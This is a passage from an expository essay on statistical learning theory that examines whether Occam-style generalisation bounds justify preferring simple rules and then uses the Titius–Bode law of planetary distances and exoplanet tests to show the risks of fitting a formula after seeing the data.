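The traveller's rectangles are few and easy to describe, but the proof of the finite-class bound uses only their number. Even so, many computer scientists read such results as support for Occam's razor, the maxim that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. If they are right, a short rule that fits the data is better evidence of a real pattern than a long rule that fits equally well.

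### Short descriptions are scarce

The best-known argument for this reading is in *Occam's Razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987). It proves that if a learner can always find a nearly shortest rule that fits the examples, in a reasonable computing time, it will also predict new examples well. Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in a textbook chapter also called *Occam's Razor*, derive the theorem from the finite-class bound by counting descriptions.

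Suppose the traveller fixes a *description language* before she tastes any papayas. The language turns strings of 0s and 1s into rules, and each string stands for at most one rule. A rule's *description length* is the number of bits in the shortest string that stands for it. There is one empty string, two strings of one bit, four of two bits, and so on, so the number of strings with at most k bits is

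1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^k = 2^(k+1) − 1.

So in any language, fewer than 2^(k+1) rules have a description length of k bits or less. If the traveller allows only rules of up to 20 bits, her class has at most 2.1 million members. To be 99 per cent confident that her rule's true error is at most 10 per cent, she needs 192 papayas by the finite-class formula. Each extra bit doubles the maximum class size and adds about seven papayas to the sample.

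Kearns and Vazirani describe such a rule as a compression of the data. Anyone who knows the grades of the 192 papayas can use the 20-bit rule to recover all 192 labels. The more the rule compresses the labels, the better the guarantee. Setting 2^(k+1)(1 − ε)^n equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, for large samples, the bound on the true error approaches 1 − 2^(−k/n). If the rule is as long as the list of labels, the bound is 50 per cent, no better than a coin toss. If it is half as long, the bound is 29 per cent, and if it is a tenth as long, 7 per cent. A rule that lists every papaya the traveller has eaten is longer than the list of labels, so it gets no useful guarantee.

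For some kinds of rule, nobody knows a fast way to find the shortest one that fits the examples, so Blumer and colleagues allowed longer ones. They assumed that some rule in the class labels every input correctly, and called the number of bits in its description s. Their "Occam algorithm" may return any rule that fits the examples and has at most s^c × n^α bits, where c is at least 1. Because α is less than 1, this limit may grow with the number of examples, n, but more slowly than the list of labels does. The table shows an example with s = 20, c = 1, α = ½ and δ = 0.01.

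| Examples | Longest rule allowed | Bound on true error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 bits | 76% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 bits | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 bits | 1.4% |

Restricting a class to short rules can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose the traveller records 1,000 yes-or-no facts about each papaya, such as whether it has spots, and considers rules that require some facts, forbid others and ignore the rest. There are 3^1000 such rules, so the formula requires 11,033 papayas. If she allows only rules that mention at most three facts, there are at most 8 billion, and 275 papayas are enough. Kearns and Vazirani describe a fast method that finds rules nearly this short when the true rule mentions few facts.

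### Rules numbered by towers of primes

Blumer and colleagues concluded that rules chosen by Occam's razor "with high probability will be predictive of future observations". The statistician Cosma Shalizi accepts their theorem but rejects this interpretation of it. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), he makes his case with a small class of long, arbitrary rules.

Suppose all the strings that describe rules are numbered in a fixed order, shortest first. If the traveller plans to eat n papayas, her class contains only the rules numbered m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than n. For m = 2, this is rule 16. For m = 3, it is rule 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. The rule number has 2,185 digits for m = 5 and 695,975 digits for m = 7, where the string is about 2.3 million bits long. For m = 11, the string is nearly a trillion bits long. If she plans to eat 100 papayas, her class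 has only 25 rules, and 20 of them have even longer strings than that.

There are 25 primes up to 100, so the finite-class bound says that the probability that some rule in the class fits 100 examples despite a true error above 10 per cent is at most 25 × 0.9^100, or about 0.0007. If the traveller had allowed every rule of up to 20 bits, the bound would be about 56, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. A perfect fit to 100 papayas is therefore good evidence that a rule is accurate if it was chosen from Shalizi's monsters, but not if it was chosen from all rules of up to 20 bits.

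Shalizi writes, "It's the restriction of the search space which really does all the work." Short rules get a good guarantee because there are few of them, and any other set as small would get the same one. He adds that the primes are not essential either, since an equally sparse, randomly chosen set of serial numbers would work as well.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, made this point nine years before Blumer and colleagues published their theorem. In *On the Connection Between the Complexity and Credibility of Inferred Models* (1978), he took a language, kept only the rules below a complexity limit, and showed that lowering the limit gave a better guarantee. But he warned, in a passage Sterkenburg quotes, that the role of simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis". An arbitrary set with the same number of rules would have given the same results.

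One reply is that Shalizi's rules are not really complex. Leuenberger (2024) asked in a mailing-list thread, *Occam's razor justification, missing page number*, whether such arguments undermine the theorem. Ming Li, who had helped to sharpen the theorem, answered that if a learner favours only a few "complex" rules, each must have low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Li is right about the primes, because "rule number 7^(7^7)" is a short description of a rule whose string has 2.3 million bits.

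But his reply fails for Shalizi's random set. If the traveller picks 25 strings of a million bits each by tossing coins, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than a million bits that produces any of them. She can still call them "number 1" to "number 25", but only if her list counts as part of the language. In that sense the rules in every small class are short, since five bits are enough to pick out any of 25 rules, but this only restates that the class is small.

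### The anti-Occam learner

The philosopher Daniel Herrmann formalized the argument in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), proving a close counterpart of the result by Blumer and colleagues. Interpreted in the same way, Herrmann's theorem would justify "Anti-Occam's Razor", a preference for complex rules. An Occam learner chooses from the C simplest rules, while Herrmann's learner chooses from the C most complex. Both classes have C members, so both learners need the same number of examples.

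He argued that neither theorem supports a preference for simple or complex rules, and that the results depend mostly on an assumption nobody had stated. According to Herrmann's conference abstract, a learner succeeds when it can restrict itself to a class that does not grow too fast and still be guaranteed to return an approximately correct rule. This requires the rules to have what he calls a similarity property, meaning that whichever C rules the learner keeps, one of them must be close enough to the truth to fit the examples.

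In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (2025), the Oxford physicists Keinath-Esmail and Louis answered that the anti-Occam learner is not well defined. Blumer and colleagues put no upper limit on the length of a description, so there may be no longest rules to choose from. Anyone can lengthen a program by adding lines that do nothing. Counting only the shortest description of each rule removes the duplicates, but for some classes finding that description is computationally infeasible.

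A similar asymmetry affects probabilities. *what is an anti occamian prior*, a question on the forum LessWrong, concerns someone who spreads probability over infinitely many rules, with no limit on their length. She cannot favour longer rules indefinitely. If she gives a particular 13-bit rule a probability of 0.01 per cent, at most 9,999 other rules can be as probable, so every rule beyond some length must be less probable. But she can still consider a thousand-bit rule more probable than any 13-bit rule.

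Keinath-Esmail and Louis have a stronger objection, which applies even if each rule has exactly one description and a longest rule exists. An Occam algorithm's length limit is by definition at least s, the length of the true rule, so its class always contains the true rule and needs no similarity property. An anti-Occam learner would have to keep every rule of s bits or more to be sure of including the true rule.

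Suppose each input consists of 20 yes-or-no facts. There are 2^20 possible inputs, just over a million, and 2^(2^20) possible rules. Removing the rules shorter than s = 20 bits barely changes the number of rules. At the usual 10 per cent error, the formula would require 7.3 million examples for the rules that remain, about seven times the number of different inputs, compared with 192 examples for the class of all rules of up to 20 bits.

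In practice the traveller does not know s. Keinath-Esmail and Louis point out that she can start with very short rules and raise the limit until some rule fits, because no description is shorter than zero bits. The bound needs a correction when she uses the data to decide where to stop, but each extra bit still loosens it only slightly. They say she could in principle order the rules by any other whole-number quantity with a lowest value. They defend description length as a convenient way to organise the search when she knows little about the problem, and do not claim that shorter rules are more credible.

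Shalizi's class shows why the ordering matters. It protects the traveller from false discoveries but gives her no reason to expect a real one. If the labels from his 25 rules are unrelated to taste and half of all papayas are tasty, the chance that any of the rules fits 100 papayas is at most 25 in 2^100. If none of them fits, she has no natural next step. Keinath-Esmail and Louis describe a similar class, built from a special sequence of primes and the digits of the Riemann zeta function. It would work very well for someone who already knew that it contained the true rule.

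Description length has this advantage only when the true rule is short. With 20 yes-or-no facts, nearly all of the 2^(2^20) possible rules have descriptions about a million bits long, because there are far fewer short strings than rules. If the true rule is one of these, the traveller needs the same 7.3 million examples once the limit is high enough for the class to include it. Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept this, and cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that a preference for simple rules does no better than guessing when averaged over all possible true rules.

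### The language of description

Shalizi thinks Keinath-Esmail and Louis are unfair to call the anti-Occam learner ill defined. He thinks it is well defined but depends on the language used to write the rules, as the original Occam learner does. Both sides have a point, because Herrmann divides the rules into finite classes, one for each input length, and a finite class with one description per rule does have a longest member. Keinath-Esmail and Louis concede that the anti-Occam learner can exist in such a scheme. Their objection about including the true rule does not depend on whether it can.

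The length of a rule depends on the language. We can change any language so that the single bit 0 stands for rule number 7^(7^7), and every other rule is a 1 followed by its old string. The rule that needed 2.3 million bits now needs one, and every other rule becomes one bit longer. The traveller needs at most seven more papayas after the change. The counting argument applies to both languages, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

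She must fix the language before she sees the data, just as she must fix the class. Otherwise she could assign the string 0 to the rule that memorises her papayas. In a later paper, Sterkenburg cites Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David on this point. In their textbook, they introduce a description-length bound as a formal justification of Occam's razor, but then say that no rule inherently generalises better than another, and that what matters is choosing the language independently of the examples.

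Keinath-Esmail and Louis do not consider this dependence a defect, because in their view learnability depends on how one writes the rules. Suppose a papaya is tasty if it meets every requirement on at least one of three lists. Finding a rule of this form that fits a set of examples is as hard as deciding whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that linked points always differ, a problem with no known fast solution. But every such rule can also be written as one long list of conditions that must all hold, where each condition holds if at least one of three facts is true. A computer can quickly find a rule of this second form that fits the examples. The second class is larger, so the learner needs more examples.

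### What the parties agree on

Critics and defenders of Blumer and colleagues all accept the theorem and agree that it does not show that simple rules are more likely to be true. Keinath-Esmail and Louis reach the same conclusion as Herrmann and say that Pearl had already reached it. They regard the 1987 paper's remarks about Occam's razor as "decorative prose", meant to give a technical result wider context.

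Herrmann disagrees with Keinath-Esmail and Louis about how much the connection between learning and short descriptions matters. Herrmann remarked that it would be more interesting to show the converse, that whenever a class is learnable, an Occam algorithm for it exists. Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved this in 1990 for many classes. Board and Pitt run a good learner on the examples and then attach a list of the few that its rule gets wrong, which makes a short description of all the labels. This works if a rule with a list of exceptions still belongs to the class. In their version, the length of the result depended on the confidence required. Keinath-Esmail removed that dependence in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (2023). But he and Louis do not think the converse justifies Occam's razor, because it shows that an Occam learner exists for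 these classes but not whether it is better than other learners.

Shalizi adds that Occam's razor is supposed to be about truth, while the theorem is about prediction, and the two aims can conflict. A scientist with little data may predict better with a model she knows to be wrong, if the correct one has too many quantities to estimate. In a separate note, *Occam's Razor* (2016), he writes that experience contradicts any hope that the truth is simple. He prefers the philosopher Kevin Kelly's proposal that an inquirer who always keeps to the simplest theory compatible with the evidence reaches the truth faster, even if the truth is complex. He admits that Kelly's theorems so far rely on somewhat unsatisfying definitions of "complexity" and "faster".

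### Capacity belongs to classes

Sterkenburg tries to preserve what is right on both sides by treating simplicity as a property of classes rather than of individual rules. The VC dimension of straight lines in the plane is three however one writes their equations, because it depends only on which labellings lines can produce. Renaming rule number 7^(7^7) changes its description length by millions of bits but doesn't change the capacity of any class that contains it. Redescribing the inputs can change capacity. For example, treating every pair of observations as one lowers the VC dimension, but it also halves the number of examples, so the relation between capacity and data still holds.

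On this view, Shalizi's class is simple although the rules in it are not. A class needs at least 32 rules to shatter five points, so his class of 25 has a VC dimension of at most four, the VC dimension of rectangles. The sine waves form a complex class because their VC dimension is infinite, even though they have only one parameter. The philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni treat VC dimension as an alternative to simplicity rather than a measure of it, partly because sine curves look simple. Sterkenburg replies that a class that can fit almost anything is complex in an ordinary sense.

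He also suggests why people so often find that simple rules work. Under most definitions of complexity, there are more complex rules than simple ones, so a class with a lower limit on complexity is usually smaller. Straight lines, for example, are a small part of the class of quadratic curves. This could explain the success of simple rules, but it does not justify preferring a rule because it is simple, since a small class can consist of complicated rules.

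Sterkenburg does justify a preference for small classes, as a means to an end. The guarantee in the fundamental theorem holds only for classes of finite VC dimension, and it gets stronger as that dimension falls. So if the traveller wants the guarantee, she has a reason to express what she already knows about papayas as the smallest class she can. Sterkenburg calls this the "core argument" for simplicity in statistical learning theory, and it does not assume that the world is simple.

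Taken alone, the argument would lead her to choose the smallest possible class, which contains a single rule, such as "all papayas are tasty". With 99 per cent confidence, that rule's training error on 127 papayas is within 14 percentage points of its true error, compared with 23 points for the 3,025 rectangles. But if half the island's papayas are bad, the rule is wrong half the time. The true error of the best rule in a class is the class's *approximation error*, and the amount by which the chosen rule is worse than the best one is the *estimation error*. The theorem limits only the estimation error.

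She has to rely on her *prior knowledge*, meaning what she knows or assumes about papayas before she collects the data, to keep the approximation error small. If she knows that both underripe and overripe fruit taste bad, she has a reason to choose rectangles over the single rule and over Shalizi's primes. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected in 1999 that the theory gives no guidance on which small class to choose, and that the chosen class will contain an accurate rule only by luck. Sterkenburg agrees that no class is justified in every situation. He thinks the guarantee is still useful, because people always begin an inquiry with some beliefs, and a method can be good relative to those beliefs.

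He also admits that people may know too little to justify a class small enough for a useful bound, and that this would seriously restrict the argument if it were usual. In such cases he recommends ranking several classes in advance and penalising the larger ones.

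## The Titius–Bode law: a short formula chosen after the data

Sterkenburg's advice to rank the classes in advance suits someone who can write them down before looking at the data. But scientists often notice a pattern first and only then ask whether it means anything. A famous example is the pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun.

In 1766 the German scholar Johann Daniel Titius translated a book on nature by Charles Bonnet and inserted two paragraphs of his own. Divide the distance from the Sun to Saturn into 100 parts, he wrote, and Mercury lies 4 parts from the Sun, Venus 4 + 3, the Earth 4 + 6 and Mars 4 + 12. Nobody had seen anything at 4 + 24, but Jupiter lay at 4 + 48 and Saturn at 4 + 96. The astronomer Johann Bode repeated the rule in 1772 and made it famous. In astronomical units (AU), which set the Earth's distance at 1, the rule is

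a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^k,

where k is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, and so on outwards. Mercury needs a k of minus infinity, which makes the second term zero.

| Body | Discovered | k | Formula (AU) | Actual distance (AU) | Error of formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | ancient | −∞ | 0.4 | 0.39 | +3% |
| Venus | ancient | 0 | 0.7 | 0.72 | −3% |
| Earth | – | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Mars | ancient | 2 | 1.6 | 1.52 | +5% |
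| Ceres | 1801 | 3 | 2.8 | 2.77 | +1% |
| Jupiter | ancient | 4 | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0% |
| Saturn | ancient | 5 | 10.0 | 9.58 | +4% |
| Uranus | 1781 | 6 | 19.6 | 19.2 | +2% |
| Neptune | 1846 | 7 | 38.8 | 30.1 | +29% |

The formula attracted little attention at first because, according to the Linda Hall Library's page on Bode, it is not too hard to find some series that matches only six numbers. Then William Herschel discovered Uranus close to the next place in the series, and astronomers began to look for a planet in the gap at 2.8 AU. In 1800 Franz Xaver von Zach planned a search by 24 astronomers, each assigned one zone of the zodiac. Giuseppe Piazzi was on his list, but according to MacTutor's *The Missing Planet*, he found Ceres, the largest asteroid, before von Zach had invited him. Ceres was at almost exactly the distance the formula gives. Neptune, discovered later, was nearly 9 AU closer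 to the Sun than the formula predicted.

### How many formulas would have done?

The formula is short, and any language for writing formulas has few short ones. But this counts in the formula's favour only if somebody fixed the language and a limit on length before looking at the distances, and Titius already knew all six planetary distances.

Half of those distances were used to set the formula's constants. Mercury's distance gives the 0.4, because the second term is zero for Mercury. Venus then gives the 0.3, and the Earth gives the doubling. In *Mendeléeff, Bode, and precognition*, the statistician Anirban DasGupta therefore disregards the good fit of these three planets, though he is impressed that the formula fits Jupiter exactly.

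That leaves Mars, Jupiter and Saturn as tests. Suppose each planet's distance is random within its region, with equal ratios of distance equally probable. A planet counts as a match if it falls within 5 per cent of any place in the series, however many places stay empty. The chance of a match is about 19 per cent for Mars and between 15 and 16 per cent each for Jupiter and Saturn, so all three would match about one time in 200.

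Those odds would be right if Titius had chosen his formula before he knew the distances. But he already knew them, so we have to count every formula and every exception that he would have accepted if it had fitted. *Bode's Law and the Missing Planet*, a 1972 note in *Nature*, lists two provisos on which the law's accuracy depends, the special value of k for Mercury and the vacant place between Mars and Jupiter. If Mercury had taken the next value in the sequence, k = −1, the formula would have put it at 0.55 AU, more than 40 per cent too far out. The series also has infinitely many places between 0.4 and 0.7 AU, all empty.

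Suppose Titius would have accepted five kinds of formula and, with each, would have allowed a special case for at most one of the six planets. He would then have had 5 × 7 = 35 recipes. If each has a 1 in 200 chance of fitting, the union bound on the chance that at least one fits rises to about 1 in 6. If he would also have allowed special cases for any two planets, there are 110 recipes, and the bound is about one half. The bound rises with the number of recipes, even though the formula and the distances stay the same.

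Nobody knows the right number, partly because Titius was not the only person searching. Krommydas and Scardigli (2023), in *Exponential distance relation (aka Titius-Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems*, trace the search back to Johannes Kepler, who proposed in 1596 that the five regular solids governed the spacing of the planets. They write that scholars looked for a law of distances for more than 170 years. A reader of Titius's paragraphs sees only the attempt that worked.

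DasGupta describes an experiment that shows how leaving out exceptions can make a formula fit. In 2003 he and the statistician Jim Zidek tried to fit Bode's formula, with suitable constants, to other short sequences of numbers. It fitted some well-behaved sequences very well, but failed on the early prime numbers and the gestation periods of ten mammals. When they left out the whale and the elephant, it fitted the gestation periods very well too.

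### Uranus, Ceres and Neptune

Once Titius had published, the class contained one formula, so new discoveries could test it fairly. On the same assumptions as before, a randomly placed planet in the region of Uranus would fall within 5 per cent of a distance in the series about one time in seven, and one in the region of Ceres about one time in six. The chance of both is about 1 in 40. This is better evidence than the original fit, though not overwhelming.

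The discovery of Uranus is also evidence for many other formulas. Saturn is 1.84 times as far from the Sun as Jupiter, and applying the same ratio again would have put the next planet at 17.6 AU, only 8 per cent short of Uranus. So the discovery favoured any rule that spaces the planets regularly, and it did less to single out Titius's version. It is also debatable whether Ceres counts as a success, because the asteroid belt contains other large bodies at different distances, including Vesta at 2.36 AU, and the belt's total mass is far smaller than any planet's.

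Neptune failed the same test badly. About three quarters of randomly placed planets in its region would have been closer to a place in the series. Many defenders chose to widen the class of functions rather than give up the formula. One way to do this was to ignore Neptune and give its place to Pluto, which was discovered in 1930 and is 39.5 AU from the Sun on average, close to the 38.8 AU that the formula gives for Neptune.

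In 1913 the astronomer Mary Blagg replaced the doubling with a ratio of 1.7275 and multiplied the result by a correction that she read from a curve drawn through the observed distances. Her formula puts Neptune at 30.13 AU, which is almost exactly right, but she had used Neptune's observed distance to draw the curve. Forty years later Archie Roy noted that six bodies discovered since her paper fitted closely. Four of the six shared places with bodies she had known about, so they were not a fair test of the formula.

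### Comparing the law with random planets

Statisticians have tried to measure how strongly the planets' distances support the law. In 1969 I. J. Good published a test in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* based on a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the observed distances are under one hypothesis than under another. He compared Bode's law with the hypothesis that planets are placed at random, with equal ratios of distance equally probable. He counted the asteroid belt as a planet and left out Mercury, Neptune and Pluto. Leaving out three planets favours the law, so he divided the ratio by five, a guessed penalty. The resulting ratio was between 300 and 700 in favour of the law.

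Bradley Efron replied in the same journal in 1971, pointing out that the gap between neighbouring planets grows with distance from the Sun for every pair except Neptune and Pluto. Bode's law implies growing gaps, but so do many other rules. When he compared the law with the hypothesis that planets are placed at random subject to growing gaps, the ratio fell to 8 to 5. He concluded that there was no compelling evidence against coincidence. Bruce Conway and Richard Zelenka repeated his analysis in 1988, ignoring only Pluto and calculating the penalty for doing so, and got a ratio of about 1.

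Hayes and Tremaine (1997), in *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws*, reject Efron's rival explanation because it has no physical basis. Their own is based on the fact that planets on neighbouring orbits disturb each other if they come too close. They generated random systems of nine planets between 0.2 and 50 AU and discarded every system in which two neighbours were too close. They measured closeness in Hill radii, a distance that grows with a planet's mass and with its distance from the star. They tried nine versions of the rule, from no restriction to a minimum separation of eight Hill radii, and kept 4,096 systems for each.

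To each system they fitted a formula of the form a + b × c^i with three adjustable constants. They also allowed the random systems the exceptions that astronomers had historically allowed the Solar System. A fit could insert one gap and ignore up to three planets. There are 130 ways to ignore at most three of nine planets, each with or without a gap, so every system had 260 chances to fit well. The argument about coincidence requires a count like this, and this one covers a single family of formulas.

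When no gaps or ignored planets were allowed, the Solar System fitted the law better than most random systems with no restriction on spacing, but this advantage disappeared as the required separation grew. The share of random systems that fitted better than the Solar System ranged from about 15 to 70 per cent when no gap was allowed, and fell as low as about 4 per cent with a gap. With a gap and three ignored planets, the Solar System's misfit was 10 to 30 times smaller than the random average. Hayes and Tremaine think this last comparison unfairly favours the Solar System, because earlier astronomers designed those exceptions to suit it. They used a rough formula of Efron's to convert their results into likelihood ratios, and none was much above 5. Counting the asteroid belt as a planet and allowing no exceptions raised the highest ratio to about 8.

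They also explain why random systems fit so well. If each planet keeps a fixed fraction V of its distance from the star clear on either side, and the planets are packed as tightly as this permits, then each is (1+V)/(1−V) times as far out as the one before. With V = 0.25, the ratio is 1.67. Looser packing gives an approximate version of the same progression. They conclude that Bode's law reflects only a tendency of stable planetary systems to be regularly spaced. On this account the pattern is real but much vaguer than 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^k.

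### Planets around other stars

Astronomers now know hundreds of other systems with several planets, so they can test the vaguer pattern. Most tests use a formula with two constants, in which each planet's orbital period is a fixed multiple of the previous planet's. The multiple can differ between systems.

Bovaird and Lineweaver (2013), in *Exoplanet Predictions Based on the Generalised Titius-Bode Relation*, fitted the relation to 68 systems with at least four known planets. Of the 31 systems, or parts of systems, that seemed most complete, 94 per cent fitted about as well as the Solar System or better. They took this as a reason to think that a poor fit elsewhere meant a missing planet. Where the fit was worse than the Solar System's, they inserted hypothetical planets in the positions that most improved it. They also predicted one more planet beyond the outermost in every system. Together,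 these made 141 predictions.

An inserted planet always lies exactly on the fitted line, so it can never count against the formula. Bovaird and Lineweaver reduced this problem by choosing the insertion that improved the fit most per added planet. They tested the method on the Solar System by hiding planets from it. The method correctly restored Uranus and the asteroid belt when both were hidden. It recovered the true system 38 per cent of the time when they hid every possible pair in turn, and 29 per cent of the time when they hid every possible set of three.

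Because they published their predictions in advance, other astronomers could check them. Huang and Bakos (2014), in *Testing the Titius-Bode law predictions for Kepler multi-planet systems*, searched data from the Kepler space telescope for 97 of the predicted planets, in 56 systems, and found five. Kepler detects a planet only if it passes in front of its star and is large enough to dim the light noticeably, so it would have missed most of the predicted planets even if they existed. Allowing for this, Huang and Bakos expected about 15 detections if the predictions were right. In the eight systems that looked complete but fitted the law badly, they expected about four and found none.

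They also found an unpredicted planet in a system that had fitted the formula better than the Solar System does. Including the new planet raised the system's misfit from 0.22 to 4.06, on a scale where the Solar System scores about 1. A defender could restore the fit by assuming more unseen planets, but then almost no discovery could refute the law. *Using the Inclinations of Kepler Systems to Prioritize New Titius-Bode-Based Exoplanet Predictions* (2014) gave a more useful response, ranking new predictions by the chance that each planet would pass in front of its star, which should triple the detection rate.

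Later studies have reached different conclusions depending on the test. *Exoplanets prediction in multiplanetary systems* (2021) reports that about 53 per cent of 229 systems fit the law better than the Solar System does, and predicts 426 more planets. Krommydas and Scardigli compared 32 systems of at least five planets with 4,000 random ones. Their measure of fit, R², equals 1 when the logarithms of the orbital periods lie exactly on a straight line. The real systems averaged 0.97 and the random ones 0.91, and Krommydas and Scardigli consider chance "reasonably excluded".

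A good fit is weak evidence here, because the random systems also score highly. Krommydas and Scardigli drew the random periods without any minimum spacing and sorted them, and any sorted list rises, so a line fits it fairly well. Their comparison rules out planets placed independently of one another, but it does not distinguish a law of distances from a minimum spacing between planets. They know that Hayes and Tremaine's stable random systems fit about as well as some real ones, and they take this as support for the formula, which they think describes a genuine property of real systems. Both sides could accept that description, but they disagree about whether the formula deserves to be called a law.

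Successful prediction would be stronger evidence than another good fit. In *Searching for Additional Planets in TESS Multi-Planet Systems* (2024), Turtelboom, Dietrich and colleagues checked predictions that Dietrich and Apai had made in 2020 for 52 systems seen by TESS, Kepler's successor. One model assumed that the ratios between neighbouring planets' orbital periods are similar, and the other assumed that periods come in clusters. By 2024, observers had reported 31 new planets or candidates in 24 of the systems. The model with similar ratios matched them better, but neither was highly predictive.

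### When a fit is probably luck

Suppose somebody counted every acceptable formula and exception, and found that luck would produce a fit as good as Titius's only one time in 1,000. This would not make the law 99.9 per cent certain to be real, because the figure is the probability of getting such a fit by luck, not the probability that luck explains the fit we have.

Suppose people propose a million numerical laws, of which one in 1,000 is real. All 1,000 real laws fit the data. If one in 1,000 of the others fits by luck, that adds 999 more, so about half of the laws that fit are coincidences. If one proposed law in ten were real, 100,000 real laws would fit and only 900 others would fit by luck. How strongly a good fit supports a law therefore depends on how often such proposals turn out to be real, which we can't learn from the distances of the planets.

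The bounds for the traveller's papayas have the same limitation. Suppose she visits 1,000 islands and eats 127 papayas on each. On one island some rectangle is perfect, and on the other 999 every rectangle has a true error above 10 per cent. Under the theorem, some bad rectangle can fit all her papayas on up to 1 per cent of islands. That is about ten of the 999, so ten of her eleven perfect fits could be misleading.

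### From a guarantee to a belief

A generalisation bound is a guarantee about a method, made before the data arrive. It does not give the probability that the sample the traveller has already drawn is misleading. Sterkenburg says the traveller needs a further step of reasoning and describes two possible ones, which go back to the statisticians Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman.

By Fisher's reasoning, either the training error of her rule is close to its true error, or something exceptional happened when she drew the sample. If she set the probability of the exceptional event at 1 per cent, it seems reasonable to dismiss it and trust the rule. But if the only alternative to an exceptional coincidence is equally rare, as in the example of the million laws, where it is a numerical law that turns out to be real, she has no good reason to dismiss the coincidence.

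Neyman's step concerns conduct. The traveller adopts a policy, such as trusting the rule when its training error is low and starting again with a different class when it is high. If she follows it for her whole life, misleading samples will lead her astray on at most 1 per cent of all the islands she visits. That may be all she needs to run a fruit business, but it is not a limit on the share of her successes that are false, which was as high as ten in eleven in the example above.

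Sterkenburg accepts guarantees of this kind as a justification for a method but leaves open how to interpret them. Testing the chosen rule on fresh examples gives a much tighter bound, since only one rule is under test, but the question remains because this bound is also a guarantee about samples in general.

The Bayesian alternative assigns a probability to the claim itself. It multiplies the odds that the law is real, given what was known beforehand, by the likelihood ratio. If the starting probability is one in 1,000, Good's ratio of between 300 and 700 raises it to between 23 and 41 per cent, while Efron's ratio of 8 to 5 leaves it below 0.2 per cent. If the starting probability is one in ten, Good's lower figure raises it to 97 per cent and Efron's raises it to 15 per cent.

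This answers the question most people want to ask, but it requires a starting probability, and reasonable people may choose different ones. Capacity matters here too, because the more formulas she would have accepted, the less she can believe in any one of them at the outset. If she thinks there is one chance in ten that some simple formula governs the distances, and she can think of 100 equally plausible formulas, each starts with one chance in 1,000.

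### Planets are not random draws

The theorems do not apply to the Solar System, because its planets are not i.i.d. draws. Each planet restricts where its neighbours can be, which is how Hayes and Tremaine explain the regular spacing. *The reliability of the Titius-Bode relation and its implications for the search* (2020) compares real systems with 900 random ones and similarly concludes that the bodies in a real system are not independent of one another. We also cannot calculate a true error from new planets, because no large one has been found since Neptune.

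The informal argument still applies, but to use it we must decide which arrangements of the planets were possible and how many of those could have matched some acceptable formula. Good, Efron, and Hayes and Tremaine used much the same planets and disagreed mainly about which arrangements to count as possible. The coin-toss calculations for papayas assumed that all labellings were equally probable, but nothing in astronomy fixes the probabilities of planetary arrangements in the same way.

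If each planetary system is instead treated as a single example, the Solar System is a sample of one and the systems around other stars are the new data. But the systems that telescopes have found are not a random sample. Huang and Bakos note that most of Kepler's multi-planet systems have their planets packed into orbits of less than 100 days. In the Solar System, only Mercury, with a year of 88 days, has an orbit that short. Turtelboom and colleagues warn that models built on Kepler's sample may not hold for planets found in other ways.

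## Handwritten digits: choosing the class from what is known

Titius had only six examples, which were not independent, and he settled on his formula after seeing them. With handwritten digits, a laboratory can collect thousands of examples from many writers, and an engineer can choose a function class before fitting it to any of them. The generalisation bounds give her a reason to choose a small class, but a small class is useful only if it contains a good rule.

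### Too small or too large

The true error of a chosen rule is the class's approximation error (the true error of its best rule) plus the estimation error (how much worse the chosen rule is than the best one). Adding rules to a class can lower the approximation error and never raises it. But it also adds rules that could fit the data by chance, so the upper bound on the estimation error rises.

The island with two quite different kinds of tasty papaya gives a numerical example of the trade-off. Suppose the best single rectangle misclassifies about 25 per cent of papayas. If the traveller may use two rectangles and call a papaya tasty when it falls in either, the best pair misclassifies about 3 per cent, and the best set of four about 2 per cent. Suppose also that the grades completely determine the taste, so the class of all 2^100 rules contains a perfect one. Whichever class she uses, she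 picks the rule with the lowest training error.

With 99 per cent confidence, every rule's training error is within one margin of its true error. At worst, her rule's training error is one margin below its true error and the best rule's is one margin above, so her rule's true error is at most the approximation error plus two margins. There are at most 3,025^2 pairs of rectangles and 3,025^4 sets of four, which gives these limits.

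| Class | Approximation error | Limit on true error, 2,000 papayas | Limit on true error, 200,000 papayas |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rectangle | 25% | 36.5% | 26.2% |
| Two rectangles | 3% | 17.6% | 4.5% |
| Four rectangles | 2% | 21.3% | 3.9% |
| Any rule | 0% | 27.3% | 2.7% |

With 2,000 papayas, the class of pairs of rectangles has the best guarantee. One rectangle is too crude for the island, and the class of all rules is too large for the sample. With 200,000 papayas, the class of all rules has the best guarantee, because the traveller has eaten about 2,000 of each kind and no longer needs to assume anything about rectangles. The right size of class therefore depends on the amount of data.

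The approximation errors in the table are assumed. On a real island, the traveller would have to judge them from what she already knows about papayas.

### No free lunch

Many readers take the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, to show that no learning method removes the need for this judgement, and even that no method is better than any other.

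Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the result with oatmeal. Somebody wants to predict whether a bowl will be tasty from its temperature, colour and smell, each of which has two possible values, so there are eight kinds of bowl. She has tried six, and all were bad. The other two can be labelled in four ways, and the table counts the mistakes three different predictions would make on them.

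| True labels of the two untried kinds | Predict bad, bad | Predict tasty, tasty | Predict bad, tasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad, bad | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| bad, tasty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| tasty, bad | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| tasty, tasty | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

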